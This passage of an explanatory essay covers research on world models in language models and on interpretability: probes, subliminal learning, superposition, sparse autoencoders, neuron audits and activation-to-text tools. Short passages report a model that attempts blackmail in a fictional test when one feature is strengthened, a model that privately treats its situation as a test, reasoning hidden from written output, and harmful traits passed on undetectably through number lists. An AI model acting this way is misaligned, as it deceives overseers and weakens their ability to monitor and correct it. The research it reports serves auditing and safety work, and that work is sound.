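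It is less clear whether better language models keep becoming more similar to image models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models don't continue the trend when ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists if the captions are clean and informative, though language and image models still agree far less than models of the same kind do.

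Similarity scores can also be misleading. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The random models can't have learned anything about the world, so their score must come from their shared design. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for model size, most of the overall similarity disappears, but agreement about neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that paper were so large that they measured only broad categories.

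*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes beyond comparing similarities. For each word, it finds the direction of change in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, these directions approximately match across text and image models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image, the model's output named a different object there. This shows that a pattern learned from text can work as a pattern for something seen. But the vision-language model had also learned from text, which may account for part of the match.

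### Maps and timelines from static vectors

Locations allow a more exact test, because every place has known coordinates. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that latent semantic analysis can recover the relative positions of cities from text. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes of Llama 2 to locate places much more accurately and to recover dates. They argued that language models learn coherent and grounded representations rather than superficial statistics, and called what they had found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

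In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of their analysis with static word vectors. Barenholtz used their 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, divided as before into names for training and testing the probe. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed it. The accuracy measure is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

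Averaged word vectors, which don't process context, explained 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death. One reason is that the vectors reflect regional vocabulary. The names of eastern places are closer to words with British spellings, such as *learnt* and *organising*, and the names of western places are closer to those of American universities, such as *Purdue*.

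An average of word vectors can't show which of several places or people a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which a program computes from the words around links to each article and from the articles linked with it. The following table covers only the places and people that have such a vector:

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
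|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia, identified entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

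For dates, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama 2. For places, they match Pythia on R² but have twice its median error. Pythia is therefore usually closer, but it must sometimes be very far off, because R² gives most weight to large errors. The comparison favours the entity vectors because they come with the right article already chosen, while a language model has to infer which place is meant from the name alone. The vectors also have an advantage because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset.

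Most of Llama 2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Always guessing the average coordinates of a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama 2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method exceeded 0.14. Words associated with a country or an era can explain this pattern, since places in the same country share a language and institutions, but these are little help in working out which town is further north.

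One of Barenholtz's further tests suggests that Llama 2 contains more geographic information than these figures show. He removed everything in the model's activations that could be predicted from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation for latitude within countries rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what GloVe vectors could predict. The ordinary probe evidently relies mainly on differences between countries, because they affect its score most, and leaves finer information unused.

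A harder test is to withhold a whole continent while training the probe, then use it to locate places there. Every method had a negative R², meaning it did worse than guessing the average position of the places. With the Americas withheld, the probe on Llama 2 had a median error of more than 150 degrees of longitude. For dates, withholding a block of years left the two language models with a little accuracy, 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama 2, and the static vectors with none.

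This failure is evidence against a simple internal map in which one direction always means east, but it doesn't rule out every kind of map. If places lie on a curved surface, as the symmetry theory of word counts implies, a linear probe can fit the continents it was trained on and still make large errors elsewhere.

Barenholtz applied the same control to two studies of pain and emotion. Static vectors ranked a description of pain above a matched control sentence 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for language models. The static vectors also identified which of 12 emotions a story was about in 41 to 51 per cent of cases, although the stories did not name the emotion. Random guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

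These results show that a successful probe can't by itself establish that a model has a world model, because word associations alone can make much the same probe succeed. They don't show that language models lack world models, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that they do. The text must contain some information about the world, including roughly where places are, because a method that uses only which words occur in which articles can place half of the locations within about 2,450 kilometres of their true positions.

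The language models in this comparison, Llama 2 and Pythia, are also old and small. Both date from 2023, and the largest model Barenholtz tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Current models may locate places more precisely or do better on withheld continents.

### Changing a model from inside

Editing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than probing them, because a model may not use the information a probe can read. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had no access to the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes could read from its activations which discs were on which squares. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.

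Static vectors can't explain this result, because a move's static vector is the same wherever the move appears, while the position after it depends on the moves before it. The model has to compute the position from the whole sequence. Barenholtz notes that the static-vector control doesn't cover such interventions. But in Othello a list of moves determines the position completely, while a news report leaves out most of what happened. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce a model of the world behind them, but it doesn't show that this always happens with ordinary text.

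Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, studied how models connect words with things. They used transcripts of speech to children that also describe the scene. Each word had one token for speech and an unrelated token for scene descriptions, so a model had to learn that the spoken *book* goes with the *book* in the scene. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "I love this" and measured how much less surprising the spoken *book* was when the scene contained a book rather than, for example, a toy.

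Early in training, this benefit was largest for words whose two tokens often occurred in the same stretch of text. Later, the benefit kept growing while its relation to these co-occurrence counts weakened. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the relation to the counts strengthened, but there was little benefit. In a transformer, the connection depended on particular attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. Switching off the heads that carry information from the scene to the predicted word raised the model's average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76.

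Wu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when photographs replaced the scene descriptions. Their models learned more than a table of direct associations, although the comparison with counts can't rule out indirect ones. Unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, these models received a description or picture of what the speakers could see with every conversation. The experiment shows how a model can connect words to a scene when it receives both, but not how far text alone can establish that connection.

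## Why the learned statistics are hard for people to inspect, as of December 2026

A model's developers can search its whole training corpus and print every parameter, but they usually can't say which passages the model learned a fact from or what a given number inside it represents. Both the text and the network contribute to this difficulty.

### Evidence without a single source

Suppose 1,000 passages each give weak evidence for the same fact, and each adds 0.005 to the logarithm of the odds that a model gives to the right answer. Together they add 5, which raises the probability from 50 to 99.3 per cent.

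| Passages removed | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| none | 99.331% |
| 1 | 99.327% |
| 100 | 98.901% |
| 500 | 92.414% |
| all 1,000 | 50% |

When a model learns a fact from many passages, removing any one of them from the training data makes practically no difference. Someone looking for the single passage that taught the model the fact would find nothing, even though the passages together were the only evidence it had.

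Influence functions estimate how removing a single training passage would change a model's answer, so they can at least rank the passages that may have shaped it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that many passages, rather than a handful, influenced a typical answer. A passage's influence also fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt, which fits models' failures on reversed facts.

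However, adding up the estimates for single passages doesn't give the effect of removing a large group. In the example, each passage contributes about 0.0033 percentage points while the other 999 are present. Multiplying by 500 gives 1.7 points, but removing 500 passages causes a drop of 6.9 points, because less and less evidence remains to make up for the loss. Researchers therefore have to retrain the model to check a large group, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar. Doing that for every answer of a large model would take too much computation.

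OLMoTrace, a text-tracing tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's complete training text for long word-for-word matches with the model's output and returns them within seconds. A match shows that the wording was in the training text, which helps people spot copied text, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact there. The search also misses paraphrases and indirect evidence.

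### Regularities too weak to notice

One earlier example was a pair of words that appears 20 tokens apart 5 per cent more often than by chance. It takes about 16 million positions of text for that excess to reach twice the random error, which is when it becomes noticeable. A person reading 250 tokens a minute would need almost 1,070 hours for that much text, and would have to know in advance which two words to count.

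A computer can count all the pairs, but the result is no easier to read. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Even if none of them were related, about 57 million would by chance exceed their expected counts by at least as much, relative to the random error, as the pair in the example. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false positives, but also many of the real regularities.

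### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Some regularities are strong enough for a model to learn quickly but mean nothing to a human reader. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list in the right format and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the original model without the instruction.

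When GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent after it. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The change can go beyond a single word. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

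Cloud and colleagues also transferred a tendency to give harmful advice. The teacher had this tendency after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions. Language models asked to inspect such lists could not reliably detect the trait, and putting the lists in a model's prompt did not pass it on.

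The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not change the preferences of Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, but they reportedly began training with the same parameters.

A model with only two parameters, a and b, shows how training on number lists can change a preference for owls. Suppose both parameters start at 0, the model's output on number lists is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher's instruction has the same effect as setting a to 1, so its output on number lists is also 1. The student is trained to match that output. Both parameters affect the output equally, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training did not involve owls. If the preference were a − b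 instead, the same training would still end with both parameters at 0.5, but the student's preference would be 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a teacher that is one small training step away from the shared starting point. If Δ is the change in the teacher's parameters and J describes how each parameter affects the outputs on the number lists, a small step of imitation changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJΔ. Then

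Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards it whenever that change affects the number lists at all.

Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models, where the effect is reliable. Most human writing also doesn't come from a teacher that shares a model's parameters. The risk is more relevant when developers train a model on text from related models, because they can't find out what the new model will learn just by checking what the text says.

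### Many concepts in few neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network made of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the vector at a position, and the layer multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the product to its output. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, which researchers had hoped to label one by one, are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to apparently unrelated things. A well-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

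One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things for other reasons, so observing such a neuron does not by itself show superposition.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts, including *dog*, *apple* and *heart*. Suppose that each concept is a direction, and that the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. *Dog* is then (1, 0), *apple* is (0.31, 0.95) and *heart* is (−0.81, 0.59). To find out how strongly a concept is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction:

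| Concepts present | Score for *dog* | Score for *apple* | Score for *heart* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| *apple* | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| *heart* | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| *dog* and *heart* | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The scheme works while only one concept is present, but *dog* and *heart* together look like a faint *apple*. If they rarely occur together, this confusion does little harm. Someone who inspects one neuron at a time sees that the first is positive for both *dog* and *apple*, and finds no neuron that represents either concept alone. This interference is much weaker in a large network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so there is room for far more concepts than neurons.

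A single coordinate of a word2vec vector has no fixed meaning either, because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the model's predictions. Rotating the values of a transformer's neurons would change the results, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own value. That makes it possible for individual neurons to have meanings, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

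If concepts are combinations of neurons, a program might recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions dₖ, called features, each with a strength fₖ of zero or more:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

It has many more features than x has dimensions, and its training minimises

|x − reconstruction|² + c × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term, with a chosen constant c, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few features describe each activation. A sparse autoencoder applied to the two neurons above could find a separate feature for each of the five concepts. But it would describe *dog* and *heart* together as *apple* with a strength of 0.62, because that reconstructs the activation exactly and makes the second term smaller than two features with a strength of 1 each would.

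Reconstructions of real models are also incomplete. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a language model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. The features therefore left out information that mattered a good deal for prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to stand for God could respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

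Features are also straight directions, while a concept may lie along a curve, as the months do. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model that represents the position of a car. When researchers moved the model's activation in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and on some paths the car suddenly appeared somewhere else.

Circuit tracing follows the effects of features from layer to layer for a particular prompt. Anthropic's researchers used it to find a model's path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They can test such a path by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes. In 2025 they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace explains one answer, so it may not show how the model handles the same question worded differently.

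### Labels that miss what a feature does

Researchers usually name a feature after the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example where this method fails. When asked for the colour of grass, a Claude model activated two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

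The difference arises because the two features affect different features in later layers. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word *green*, while Feature A connects to features for the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, suppressing Feature A changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

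They then made 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| passages that activate it | 0.457 |
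| passages, and words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| passages, and later features it affects | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions did barely better than guessing. The groups had been chosen to be difficult, and the researchers call the work preliminary, but this kind of mistake could matter in a safety test. Of several features that seemed to concern desperation, only one led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a fictional scenario when strengthened. Probes can mislead for a related reason, since static word vectors pass many of the same tests.

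### Whether neurons are readable after all

Much of this work assumes that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that the neuron responding to both cats and cars detects the V-shaped outlines they share, and that better tools show most other neurons also respond to things with a common theme.

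| Model and date of the audit | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | about 70% of 500 random neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained |

The last row treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. As thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports two audits of the same network, GPT-2 XL. Its neurons have not changed, so better tools and a different standard must account for the difference between the two audits' results.

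Cammarata thinks a single neuron comes to detect varied things by generalising gradually. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain *iy*. Indirect association would produce this kind of last step, because *diy* and "do it yourself" occur in similar contexts. Another neuron responded to *pr*, to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more words with *pr*.

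Cammarata finds that when an image network has fewer neurons, the neurons stand for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones. Similarly, word vectors with few dimensions keep broad patterns and lose finer ones.

The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far a researcher looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the weak activations matter in another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, training on a quarter less text would raise loss by about the same amount. The increase is small given how many activations were removed, but an average over all text can hide larger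 increases on rare subjects, where weak regularities matter most.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The descriptions were less complete when used to simulate a neuron word by word, recovering 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, and only for its strong activations. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

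In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name *John* more likely, both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, never mentions John. The neuron seems to have unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

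They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons stand for concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret them, but no single neuron stores the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides further support by tracing circuits through ordinary neurons and finding that the neurons give as sparse a description as an autoencoder's features do.

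Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that even a good account of each neuron might not give a complete picture, because neurons can have different effects in combination. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so it has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and current models have many more.

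Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The study included models with traits from subliminal learning, which reading the training text would not help an auditor find.

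### Translating activations into text

Some of the largest research groups no longer have a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

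The need for such translations is also growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about that reasoning from what it writes.

One translation method uses two copies of the model under study. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the first copy to describe an activation in words and the second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both copies receive a greater reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred from many small clues, such as a user's occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without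 mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable. Both copies also start from the same model, which is the condition under which lists of numbers can carry a preference. So the wording of a description could in principle contain patterns that help the second copy but that people can't detect. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

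### Predicting representations from word counts

The theories of Karkada and colleagues and of Nava and Wyart predict a network's representations from word counts, without inspecting the network. They explain thousands of weak associations between words with something people understand, such as the time of year or a tree of categories. Researchers can also test the explanation by changing the counts. In one test, they deleted the months' associations with each other, and the months still formed a circle.

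These calculations work best when researchers already know what to look for. The order of the months is familiar, so researchers can easily choose the right twelve words and recognise the result. But only the strongest patterns in Wikipedia's word counts had recognisable subjects, and the hundredth strongest had none. Anyone can calculate those patterns exactly from a table of pair counts, without hidden layers, so part of the difficulty comes from the statistics themselves. A pattern can be real and useful for prediction without matching any concept that people have a name for.

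The proofs also apply only to static vectors. Im and colleagues' formulas do cover transformers with attention, but are accurate mainly at the start of training. Predicting the later stages would require a theory of how the model combines many words at once, and no table of counts is large enough to supply the statistics that theory would need.
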